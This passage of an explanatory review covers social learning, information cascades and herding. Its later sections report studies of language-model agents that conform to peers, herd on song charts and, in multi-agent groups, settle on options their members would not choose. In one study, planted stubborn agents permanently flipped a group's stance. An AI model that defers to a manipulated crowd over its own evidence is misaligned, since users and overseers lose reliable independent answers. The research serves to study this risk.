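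Agents still experiment less than would be best for the group, but the shortfall becomes unimportant when changes are rare. However, the model assumes an infinite population. With 100 matches between changes, agents experiment after only about one draw in three million under the same approximation. At that rate, some agents in an infinite population are always experimenting, but a group of ten would almost never include one. Members of a small group would have to experiment much more often, and the model does not show whether they would choose to.

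### Experiments with people

In *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase Human Adaptability?*, the psychologists Tatsuya Kameda and Daisuke Nakanishi tested Rogers's result with 300 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. The students played a computer game called "Where is the rabbit?" For 60 rounds, they guessed which of two nests a rabbit was in and earned 30 yen for each correct guess. The rabbit moved in 20% of the rounds.

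Some students played alone, while others played in groups of six. From the second round on, group members saw what three randomly chosen members had guessed in the previous round, but not whether those guesses were right, before making their own guess. All the students could also use a search machine that gave an imperfect clue to the rabbit's current location. A student who relied on the machine alone would be right about 67% of the time. Searching was free for some students and cost 15 yen per round for others. Every five rounds, students saw how much they had earned so far, and group members also saw one another's totals.

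When searching cost money, group members searched less than students who played alone, and the gap widened over time. The differences between groups also shrank, which suggests the groups were approaching a stable mixture of searchers and free-riders. Kameda and Nakanishi had found a similar mixture in a 2002 study with the same game.

Students in groups earned more on average than students who played alone, which goes against Rogers's result, but they did not guess more accurately overall. Copying may have improved accuracy when searching was free, since the previous guesses then reflected plenty of new information, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

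When searching cost money, the extra earnings seem to have come mainly from spending less on searches. A search cost 15 yen but raised the expected reward in that round by only about 5 yen over a random guess. The evidence for higher earnings is also weaker than it looks, because the statistical test treated all 300 students as independent, although 216 of them played in groups whose members influenced one another.

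Each student could also search in one round and copy in the next, so the experiment tests a more flexible group than Rogers's fixed explorers and imitators. In Kameda and Nakanishi's simulations, agents that switched selectively between searching and copying earned more on average than a population that could not copy, across a broad range of conditions.

### The 2010 social learning tournament

Rogers compared two simple strategies, but there are many other ways to combine copying and exploring. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, held a computer tournament to find out which worked best. They received 104 strategies and ran them against one another in simulated populations of 100 agents. Each agent could perform any behaviour it had learned from a set of 100, and the payoffs changed over time.

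In each round, an agent could explore and learn a new behaviour at random, observe what other agents were doing, or perform a behaviour it already knew. Only performing earned points, so an agent that explored or observed earned nothing that round. Observing could also give an agent wrong information. Agents died at random and the more successful ones had more offspring, so good strategies spread.

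Strategies that relied heavily on copying did very well. The winning strategy, *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing others and gave less weight to older information.

Copying won because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so observing them yielded a behaviour that had already been selected, while exploring yielded a random one. The best of five random behaviours, for example, is better than about 83% of all behaviours on average, compared with 50% for a behaviour found by exploring. Even an imitator that copied an agent at random therefore benefited from that agent's selection. Imitators have no such advantage in Rogers's model, where explorers always find the correct behaviour and an imitator can at best match them.

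But the winning strategies were not the best for the population. Strategies that did little except copy could take over populations that mixed copying with exploring, and this could lower the average payoff. These heavy copiers did well in competition because they could use other agents' discoveries, and they lost part of this benefit once most other agents were copying too.

The tournament results therefore differ from Rogers's on how well copying can do, but they support the concern about what happens when copying spreads.

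### An AI system that learns from everyone

People can now learn from AI systems that have learned from what people have written. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds a highly simplified AI system of this kind to Rogers's population. After every round, the system learns from all the agents at once. Its chance of giving an agent the correct behaviour equals the share of agents who had that behaviour.

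The simulations had 1,000 agents and a 1% chance that the environment would change in each round. Exploring succeeded 66% of the time and carried a small penalty, while learning from the AI system carried none. Agents with the correct behaviour had a 93% chance of surviving each round, compared with 85% for the others. New agents usually inherited their way of learning from the survivors. Collins and colleagues ran each simulation for 200,000 rounds and averaged the results from the last 50,000.

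When all the agents were explorers, about 58% of them had the correct behaviour in the long run. Adding the AI system did not change this figure, even when learning from other agents became harder or less reliable by comparison. The system made the group's existing knowledge easier to get but added nothing to it, so more agents stopped exploring until the advantage was gone.

One equation published by Collins and colleagues does not match these simulations. It multiplies an imitator's chance of success by the 93% survival rate and the 99% chance that nothing has changed. Imitators would then always do 92% as well as the population average, whatever their share of the population, and copying could never spread. In the simulations, copying spreads until imitators and explorers do equally well, as in Rogers's model, so the simulation results are a better guide than the equation.

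Collins and colleagues also tested several ways to improve the outcome:

- **Restricting access.** They made the AI system unavailable whenever exploring was more likely to succeed. Agents relied on it much less, but the population's average did not change.
- **Checking the answer.** Agents could try the system's answer and explore if it failed. This raised the average, as critical social learning does, although the gain was smaller when the environment changed very quickly.
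- **Updating the system.** Frequent updates helped up to a point, after which more of them made little difference. Updates that were too rare lowered the average, especially in a fast-changing environment.
- **Letting the system explore.** The average rose substantially if the system could explore cheaply and reliably. If it explored often but was usually wrong, the average fell unless agents checked its answers.

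An agent that decides in advance whether to use the AI system may avoid a bad source, but it still has to accept whatever its chosen source provides. If it checks the answer instead, it can reject a mistake and replace it with something new, which other agents and the AI system can then learn.

Relying on an AI system might also make people worse at working things out for themselves. To model this, Collins and colleagues cut an agent's chance of exploring successfully by 10% each time it used the system. After seven uses, the agent succeeded less than half as often as before. Even when agents checked the system's answers, the average fell below the level that critical social learning otherwise achieved. If agents could also learn from one another, they gradually stopped using the AI system, and the average stayed high.

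### Assigning agents to teachers

In these simulations, how each agent learns depends on inheritance and chance. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a central program called an orchestrator instead decides how each agent should learn.

The simulation had 1,000 agents who differed in how well they explored, and three AI systems. One system learned from the agents who had just explored, another from those who had just copied, and the third from everyone. Without the orchestrator, agents explored, copied a random agent or used a randomly chosen AI system. The share of agents with the correct behaviour settled at 0.578, almost the same as with explorers only.

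The orchestrator tracked the performance of every agent and every way of learning, then gave each agent the option with the best expected result. It could assign an agent to copy only one of its ten nearest neighbours, and one of the AI systems was always unavailable. Despite these limits, the share of agents with the correct behaviour rose to 0.926.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that orchestration resolves the paradox, and the gain is large. But the orchestrator also removes the conflict of interest that causes the paradox, because it can assign agents to explore instead of letting them choose whether to explore or free-ride. It also appears to keep separate performance records for each state of the environment, which would require it to know the current state. Agents in Rogers's model lose some fitness to get that information, so part of the improvement may come from giving it to the orchestrator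 without that loss.

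## Choosing one after another: information cascades

Rogers's imitators copy whoever they meet, without considering how that agent reached its choice. But even if every agent reasons perfectly about what other agents' choices reveal, and the better option never changes, the group can settle on the worse option and stay there. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because earlier patients refused them. Each refusal may be sensible, since an earlier patient might have known of a problem, but a long run may rest on the doubts of the first one or two.

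*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explained how this happens. Abhijit Banerjee independently published the same conclusion that year.

### Two agents can decide for everyone

Agents choose one at a time between two options, A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Before choosing, each agent receives a private signal that points to the better option with probability p. It also sees what every earlier agent chose, but not their signals or results. Suppose p = 0.7 and B is better.

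The first agent has only its own signal and follows it. The second agent can work out that signal from the first agent's choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin.

If the first two agents both choose B, the third agent knows that the first had a B signal. The second probably had one too, although it might have had an A signal and chosen B on the coin toss. The two choices are about three times as likely if B is better than if A is. Even if the third agent has an A signal, the odds are still 1.3 to 1 in favour of B. It therefore chooses B whatever its signal, and this starts an information cascade. Its choice reveals nothing about its signal, so the fourth agent is in the same position, and so is every agent after that.

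If the first two agents choose differently, the second agent's signal must have contradicted the first's. The signals cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. Given that B is better, the first two choices have these probabilities:

P(both choose B) = p × [p + (1 − p)/2] = p(1 + p)/2 = 0.595

P(both choose A) = (1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p/2] = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 = 0.195

P(they split) = p(1 − p) = 0.21

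A split returns the group to the start, so the chance that it eventually ends in a correct cascade is the first probability divided by the chance that there is no split:

P(correct cascade) = 0.595/(1 − 0.21) = 0.753

The chance of a wrong cascade is 0.195/0.79 = 0.247. Only 4.4% of groups have not entered a cascade, right or wrong, after four agents have chosen, and only 0.04% after ten.

Copying therefore helps a little. The first two agents are each right 70% of the time, the third 74.2% and the fifth 75.1%, but no later agent exceeds 75.3%. If three agents pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be right 78.4% of the time, and with 25 signals they would be right 98% of the time. Even the millionth agent in the sequence is less accurate than three agents pooling their signals, although a million signals have arrived by then.

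An agent doesn't need to remember the whole sequence, because a lead of two choices for either option is enough to start a cascade. A running total, such as a sales figure, can therefore start one too.

In Banerjee's model, agents choose from a continuous range of options, and only one point gives a reward. Some agents have no signal, and the others have one that is either exactly right or pure noise. An agent has a real chance of being right if it copies another's choice exactly, but gains nothing by choosing a nearby point. Many agents can therefore copy an early mistake, even when there are infinitely many options.

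### Better information can make the group worse

Suppose the first agent's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, and everyone knows this. The second agent follows the first even if its own signal disagrees, and so do all the others. The whole group then relies on one signal, so its accuracy is barely above 70% instead of 75.3%. An equally accurate public announcement, made before anyone chooses, has the same effect.

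Choosing in a different order can reduce this problem. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so the junior judges gave their opinions before they could defer to the senior ones.

A small charge for signals is also harmful. If the first agent buys a signal and acts on it, a second signal of the same accuracy could at most produce a tie, so it cannot give the second agent a reason to choose differently. The second agent therefore copies instead of buying a signal, as does everyone after it, which is another example of the information externality.

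### A small amount of news can break a cascade

A cascade does not get stronger as it grows, unlike most kinds of conformity, because the choices made after it starts carry no information. In the example, a cascade rests on evidence worth about 1.3 signals, whether ten agents or a million have joined it. A contrary public signal that is right more than 57% of the time is enough to make the next agent take its own signal into account.

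Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public signals would help a group of 1,000 agents. When private signals are right 75% of the time and there are no public signals, 81% of groups end up in a correct cascade. This rises to 86% if an average of one public signal of the same quality arrives per 1,000 agents, and to 98% if an average of ten arrive.

They also describe 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village. The share planting a new hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers decided the hybrid tasted worse. This is consistent with a fragile cascade, but it is not a clear example because the growers had also learned from eating the maize themselves.

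Cascades can break even without news. Suppose that after 100 agents have chosen, there is a 10% chance that the better option is redrawn at random, and so a 5% chance that it changes. The 101st agent knows that the old evidence may be out of date, so it goes back to following its own signal, and a new cascade eventually forms. Bikhchandani and colleagues put the chance that the group switches options at a little over 9%, nearly twice the chance that the better option has changed.

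### Adding explorers

Now suppose that every tenth agent is an explorer that follows its own signal whatever the others do, and that everyone knows which agents are explorers. If a wrong cascade has formed on A, the next explorer chooses B with probability 0.7. That choice reveals its signal, which leaves so little evidence for A that the following agent uses its own signal again. A correct cascade can break in the same way, but explorers contradict it only 30% of the time, so the evidence increasingly favours B.

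After 110 agents, 11 explorers have revealed their signals. An imitator that relied only on the majority signal among them would be right 92% of the time. After 250 agents, it would be right 98% of the time. Imitators that also use the other evidence do at least this well, and their accuracy approaches 100% as more agents choose.

The explorers stay at 70% accuracy, while the group as a whole approaches 97%. In the long run, explorers are 30 percentage points less accurate than the imitators around them and about 5 points less accurate than they would be if everyone copied. Any explorer would do better by copying, so the group needs some reason for explorers to keep exploring, as it does in Rogers's model.

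Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, suggest that overconfidence could counter information cascades. Their "entrepreneurs" trust their own information too much, so they ignore the herd and reveal what they know. They also make more mistakes and die more often. Groups benefit from having some entrepreneurs, but selection within each group works against them. The balance between these forces can keep overconfidence from disappearing. The best proportion of entrepreneurs depends on the size of the group, the accuracy of private information and the degree of overconfidence.

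Very slight overconfidence can help the group without harming the overconfident agent. When the second agent's signal contradicts the first agent's choice, both options are equally likely to be better, so following its signal is as good as tossing a coin. Its choice then always reveals its signal. If everyone knows that the second agent behaves this way, the chance of an eventual correct cascade rises from 75.3% to 80.6%. But wrong cascades can still occur unless some agents keep following their own signals however strong the evidence against them becomes.

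Another approach is to hide the others' choices from the first agents so that they explore. If 25 agents choose in isolation and then everyone sees the results, later agents are right at least 98% of the time. The first 25 together make about 1.2 fewer correct choices than they would have in the ordinary sequence, but the next six agents more than make up for this.

### How many explorers are enough

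Exploring one time in ten forever is wasteful, since the explorers keep making mistakes long after the imitators know the answer. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) works out how quickly exploration should decline. In its model, agent t follows its own signal with some probability and otherwise makes the best choice it can from its signal and the earlier choices. The others know these probabilities but can't tell which agents are exploring.

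The probability of exploring must fall toward zero, because an explorer is wrong 30% of the time. But if it falls too fast, there may be too few explorers to end a wrong cascade. Peres and colleagues proved that the best probability is proportional to 1/t, which makes each agent's chance of error shrink at the same rate.

For signals that are right 70% of the time, their formula gives a probability of about 24/t that agent t explores. The first 24 or so agents all explore. On average, roughly 110 of the first 1,000 agents are explorers, as are 170 of the first 10,000 and 280 of the first million. Each tenfold increase in group size adds about 55. In the long run, agent t is wrong with a probability of about 7/t, or 0.07% for the ten-thousandth agent. The formula describes very long sequences, so its figures for the first few hundred agents are only a rough guide.

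### When imitators misjudge the number of explorers

In a cascade, only the explorers who disagree with the crowd can be distinguished from imitators. Imitators can use the number of these dissenters to judge whether the crowd is right. If 10% of agents explore, 3% of choices go against a correct cascade and 7% against a wrong one. An imitator that knows the share of explorers can eventually work out which kind of cascade it is in.

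An imitator that is wrong about the share of explorers may misread the same evidence. The economist Aislinn Bohren modelled this problem in 2016, and Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the model in their survey. The table applies its logic to signals that are correct 70% of the time when the true share of explorers is 10%.

| Share of explorers that imitators assume | Dissent they expect if the crowd is right | Dissent they expect if the crowd is wrong | What happens in the long run |
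|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 1.4% | They keep switching between options |
| 10% | 3% | 7% | They settle on the better option |
| 40% | 12% | 28% | They become certain of one option, which may be the worse one |

Imitators who assume 2% see more dissent than they expect even when the crowd is right. They take this as evidence that the crowd is wrong, leave the better option, and later return to it for the same reason. Imitators who assume 40% always see less dissent than they expect, so they trust a wrong crowd more and more. Unlike an ordinary cascade, theirs becomes harder to break as it grows.

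The estimate does not have to be exact. In this example, imitators eventually learn the truth if they assume a share between about 6% and 15%.

### Strong signals, finer choices and moving prices

In the basic model, every signal is equally weak, so none can outweigh a cascade. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that if signals can be arbitrarily strong, the group eventually settles on the better option. Suppose that a signal is a number s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if B is better and 2 − 2s if A is. A value of 0.99 favours B by 99 to 1, a value of 0.999 favours it by 999 to 1, and there is no upper limit. However many agents have chosen A, someone will eventually receive a signal strong enough to make them choose B. Later agents know that only a very strong signal could have caused this, so they treat the choice as strong evidence for B.

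If the densities are instead 1/2 + s and 3/2 − s, no signal favours either option by more than 3 to 1, and the group can keep choosing the wrong option forever. Each agent might still choose differently from the crowd, but the chance of this shrinks so quickly that from some point on nobody does.

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that we cannot tell from data whether strong signals are extremely rare or never occur. Even when agents are certain to learn eventually, learning can be very slow. For some distributions of signals, the expected time until the last mistake is infinite.

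More finely graded choices can also help, because they reveal more about an agent's signal. In one version they analyse, agents choose a number between 0 and 1, the correct answer is either 0 or 1, and larger errors are penalised disproportionately. When signals are right 70% of the time, offering five evenly spaced choices instead of three reduces the typical long-run error from 0.5 to below 0.2. But when signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 choices are no better than three, because agents still cluster near the middle.

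In financial markets, prices can prevent cascades by moving with each trade. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) describes a version of a 1998 model by Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and the price always equals its expected value given the earlier trades. If each trader's signal is right 70% of the time, two purchases raise the price from 50 to about 84. A trader whose signal suggests the asset is worth 0 then values it at 70, so it sells. Because the price already includes the information from earlier trades, the trader's own signal is its only reason to buy or sell.

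Herding can return if the price moves too slowly. In another version, the market maker who sets the price believes there is only a 15% chance that anyone has useful information, so two purchases raise the price only to 58. An informed trader knows that the purchases probably reflect real information, so even with a bad signal it values the asset at 69 and buys. Such a herd is temporary because the price keeps moving and eventually makes private signals relevant again.

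### Why large groups learn slowly

Agents in the basic model choose only once. In *Rational Groupthink* (2014), Harel, Mossel and colleagues studied agents who receive a new signal and choose again in every period, after seeing all the others' past choices. These agents always learn the truth eventually, so the question is how fast they learn it.

A lone agent's chance of being wrong after t periods falls roughly as e^(−rt), where r depends on the quality of its signals. If n agents share their signals, it falls as e^(−nrt), so ten agents learn ten times as fast. If they see one another's choices but not one another's signals, adding agents soon stops helping. If the signals are normally distributed, the chance of error then falls no faster than e^(−4rt), however many agents there are. In the long run, four agents sharing signals do better than a thousand who see only one another's choices.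 The thousand use at most 0.4% of their information.

The delay comes from early agreement on the wrong option. Each agent needs strong private evidence to break with a unanimous group, and each period without a dissenter makes the consensus look slightly more reliable. Harel and colleagues proved that if such a consensus lasts long enough, every member's own signals will almost certainly point to the right option. Each member still doesn't switch, because they believe the others' agreement outweighs this evidence.

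These rates describe the long run. Early on, if each agent's signals have a fixed quality, a big enough group is almost always right from the second period. To separate the effect of group size from that of more information, Harel and colleagues also weakened each signal as the group grew, keeping the total information per period constant. In that case, over any fixed number of periods, a large enough group will almost certainly keep following the first-period majority, which is right at most 84% of the time. If the agents had pooled their signals, they would have been right 98% of the time after four periods.

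### Cascades among people

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the basic model in the laboratory in 1997. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b". Participants took turns privately drawing a ball from an urn chosen at random, then announced which urn they thought it was. A single draw therefore matched the correct urn's majority label two thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of 56 rounds, and in some of them participants settled on the wrong urn.

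Most participants reasoned as the theory predicts, but many did not. According to Peres and colleagues, those who departed from it often relied mainly or entirely on their own draw. Such departures often broke cascades in later experiments with sequences of 20 or 40 choices. At least one cascade formed in each of the 322 sequences, but only 25 sequences had a cascade that nobody broke.

The usual explanation is that people give their own signals too much weight, which makes them a little like explorers. A person who breaks a correct cascade is probably making a mistake, but the same tendency keeps wrong cascades from lasting. The short sequences in the first experiment therefore made cascades look more permanent than they are among people.

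People do not always trust their own information, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

### Language models as traders

Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, tested whether AI systems herd. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, in which 32 financial professionals in London traded in the market described above. Each participant received a white or blue signal that was right 70% of the time, saw the earlier trades and the price, and could buy, sell or do nothing. Hansen and Lee gave nearly the same instructions to four large language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

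Across different versions of the market, the models bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models made the same trade whatever their signal in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the trend.

The gap does not mean that half of the professionals' decisions were herding. In the version where prices adjusted fully, the professionals followed both signals 46% of the time. In another 19% of decisions, they followed one signal and declined to trade on the other. Together, these two kinds of decision made up 65% of the professionals' decisions and 90% of the models'.

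Following a private signal is also not always the most profitable choice, although Hansen and Lee call it "rational" throughout. It is best when prices adjust fully, but when they adjust too slowly or not at all, a trader sometimes earns more by following the crowd. The models often missed these opportunities, so Hansen and Lee tried a second set of instructions that explained when herding would maximise profit. The models then ignored their signals more often when this was profitable, but they were still reluctant to follow the crowd. They could therefore act on advice about when to herd, but this does not show that a general instruction to maximise profit would lead them to herd.

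Their independence also depended on superficial details. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the models rarely traded correctly on their signals. All four models are several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

Other experiments from 2025 found that language models could be strongly influenced by their peers. Weng, Chen and Wang showed models other agents' answers to reasoning questions and found that the models often conformed, especially when the majority was larger. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar found that a model was more likely to change its answer if it was unsure of that answer and its peers seemed confident. How the experimenters presented the peers' answers also made a difference.

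These results are compatible with Hansen and Lee's because the tasks differ. The traders knew exactly how reliable their signals were, while a model answering a question has to judge how far to trust its own reasoning. The traders also saw a price that already included some or all of what earlier trades had revealed. A model answering a question sees no such price, so another agent's answer may contain useful information that the model has not yet taken into account. A model that changes its answer may therefore be acting sensibly or deferring too much, and the rate of conformity alone does not show which.

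## Visible popularity: song charts and majority opinion

In the urn experiments on cascades, one answer was right and participants heard the earlier guesses in order. A bestseller list or download counter shows only how many others chose each item, not in what order or why. Tastes also differ, so there may be no right choice. To measure how much a visible count changes what becomes popular, researchers have to let the same items compete several times.

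### The Music Lab experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) used a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to any song, rate it and then download it for free.

In each of two experiments, the site assigned visitors at random to nine "worlds". One was an independent world of about 1,400 people, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, so all of them were explorers. The other eight were influence worlds of about 700 people each. Visitors there also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, and they could use or ignore this information. Every world started with no downloads.

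The two experiments differed in how the influence worlds displayed the songs. Under weak influence, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. Under strong influence, they appeared in a single column, ranked by downloads.

A song's market share is its fraction of all the downloads in its world. Its share in the independent world indicates how much it appeals to this audience when nobody sees what others chose. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. If m_i is the share of song i and there are S songs, then:

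G = Σ_i Σ_j |m_i − m_j| / (2S)

Inequality is 0 if all songs are equally popular and close to 1 if one song gets every download. Unpredictability measures how much a song's share depends on which world it is in. A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its share across all 28 pairs of influence worlds, and U is the average over all songs. For comparison, the experimenters repeatedly split the independent world into two random halves and measured the differences between them.

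In both experiments, song popularity was more unequal in all eight influence worlds than in the independent world, and it was less predictable. Both effects were larger when the site ranked the songs. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) recalculated the Gini coefficient from the original data. It was about 0.19 when people chose independently, 0.15 higher under weak influence and 0.31 higher under strong influence. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

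The download counts probably influenced mainly which songs people listened to, rather than whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Participants had to listen to a song before downloading it. According to Salganik and colleagues' published figures, they downloaded 30% of the songs they heard under weak influence, compared with 29% in the matching independent world. Under strong influence, the figures were 40% and 39%. However, these averages could hide effects on individual songs.

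The comparison between weak and strong influence is less reliable than the comparisons within each experiment. Ranking the songs also moved the popular ones to the top of the page, where people would have noticed them anyway. The participants also differed, with 36% female in the first experiment and 74% in the second.

### How a chart can correct itself

A song chart that doesn't match what people like may still be moving closer to it. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that popularity matched appeal more closely as downloads accumulated. Hashemi and colleagues repeated this test by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. The rank correlation between downloads and independent appeal rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second under weak influence, and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. The correlation increased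 in 15 of the 16 influence worlds.

In *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019), van de Rijt also reports a new experiment with enough choices for each trial to settle. The better option eventually became more popular in every trial. Van de Rijt attributes this to some people resisting popularity and choosing what is best. Their choices raise the better option's count, which gives later people a reason to choose it too.

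Whether this works depends on how strongly the others follow the count. Suppose that B is better than A, but only one of the first ten agents chose B. From then on, 30% of agents are explorers, who choose B 70% of the time. The rest are imitators. If each imitator copies a random earlier choice and B's current share is x, the next agent chooses B with this probability:

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7x = 0.21 + 0.7x

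At x = 0.1, the probability is 0.28, so B's share tends to rise. It approaches 70% slowly, because each new choice is a smaller part of the total. On average, B has 40% of the choices after 100 agents, 55% after 1,000 and 62% after 10,000. The gap to 70% halves each time the number of choices grows about tenfold.

If the imitators always choose the leading option instead, only explorers choose B while it is behind. The next agent chooses B with probability 0.21, and B's share normally levels off near 21%. More than 71% of agents would have to be explorers for B to catch up reliably. With 30% explorers, the group can therefore correct a chart if the imitators follow popularity in proportion, but not if they always choose the leader.

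In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the true popularity of the songs in a market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the inversion did not sustain itself across the whole market, and the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

### Song charts made by language models

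Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with 168,480 agents built on 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs so that none could have been in the models' training data, and showed the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and favourite genres. It picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Its recommendations updated the counts before the next agent's turn.

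For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently and 720 entered each of 16 influence worlds. In the eight worlds with weak influence, agents saw the titles in random order with the counts next to them. In the eight with strong influence, agents also saw the counts, but the titles were sorted by popularity.

To measure how far an influence world strayed from independent judgment, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

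D = Σ_i p(i) ln[p(i)/q(i)]

Here p(i) is song i's share of recommendations in the influence world and q(i) is its share in the independent world. They added half a recommendation to every song's count to avoid dividing by zero. D is zero if the two charts match. Under strong influence, D averaged 1.19 across the 13 models. Since e^1.19 is about 3.3, a typical recommendation in the influence world went to a song whose share there was about 3.3 times its share in the independent world.

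The models' mean divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because ranking the songs raised the models' divergence by roughly 65%, while the human figure must have nearly quadrupled. People tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, but most models showed little such tendency.

The models' charts also differed greatly from one another. Under strong influence, U averaged 0.0239. About 57% of the recommendations would have to move to different songs to turn one world's chart into another's, compared with about 7% for two groups choosing independently.

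Much of this variation came from the earliest choices. The table shows how closely popularity in the influence worlds matched independent appeal, and how closely later choices matched those of the first 30 agents. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

| Group | Influence | Correlation with independent appeal | Correlation with the first 30 agents' choices |
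|---|---|---|---|
| People | Weak | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| People | Strong | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | Weak | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Reasoning models | Strong | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | Weak | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Other models | Strong | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The last column exaggerates the difference between people and models. Thirty people downloaded only about 35 to 40 songs, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations, so chance affected the early human choices more. But the smaller number of human choices cannot explain why independent appeal predicted popularity so poorly in some models. In Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, the correlation between independent appeal and popularity under strong influence was only 0.12, while the first 30 agents' choices predicted the rest almost perfectly.

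The models' charts did not consistently correct themselves either. Some moved toward independent appeal and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. This matters less for GPT-5, whose charts stayed fairly close to its independent choices, than for Gemma 3 4B. Each world also ended after 720 agents, and correction can take much longer, as in the example with A and B.

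More capable models tended to herd less. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, the latter just short of statistical significance. Most of the high scorers were reasoning models, and a sample of 13 models is too small to separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability. GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did under strong influence.

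The comparison with people is only approximate, because they heard different songs from the agents, chose how many to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. Each group of agents also used a single model. The experiment did not test intermediate shares of explorers, since all the agents chose independently in one world and all of them saw the counts in the others. The results therefore do not show how many explorers it would take to keep a chart close to the songs' appeal when agents choose independently.

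### Following the majority between meaningless options

In the song experiments, both taste and influence affect choices. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed taste in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) by having agents choose between two options called "k" and "z". They picked one agent at a time, showed it all the other agents' current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, earned nothing for agreeing and were not told to follow the majority.

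Let m be the share of agents on k minus the share on z. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability of choosing k approximately followed this formula:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of agents support k, so m = 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses k with probability 0.60, the same as if it copied a randomly chosen agent. With β = 2, the probability is 0.69, and with β = 0.5 it is 0.55. A small majority therefore tends to grow if β is above 1 and to shrink if it is below 1.

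Reaching unanimity takes a stronger force. Even when all the others agree, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at a time. This number is less than one if β is greater than ½ ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time to reach unanimity grows only with the logarithm of group size above this threshold but exponentially below it, where a large group practically never becomes unanimous.

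For most models, β also falls as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues combined the two trends to estimate the largest group that can reach consensus in a reasonable time. This limit was generally higher for more capable models. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

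*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduces the formula and suggests why the force weakens. Agents recognised a three-to-one majority in a list of any length, but they responded less to a narrow majority as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues, however, found no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks. Agents may detect a narrow lead but give it too little weight.

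### Groups that settle on what their members would not choose

Real options have meanings, and models often favour one option over another. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) added a bias h to the formula, so that P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

In one example, groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split moved to "gender self-identification". When 90% of the agents started on "biological sex classification", almost all groups stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups moved to "renewable energy" whatever the starting majority.

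A large group can get stuck on one option even if its members strongly prefer the other. According to the formula, this can happen with β = 2 even if each agent would choose the preferred option up to 74% of the time when the group is evenly split. With β = 3, the figure is 93%. More than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B fell in the range where groups can get stuck this way, as did 30% of those for ChatGPT.

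Temporary pressure can therefore have lasting effects. On the gender question, the experimenters added 35 agents that always supported one side to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the experimenters removed those agents. On the energy question, the group returned to its original position even after the experimenters had added and removed 225 such agents.

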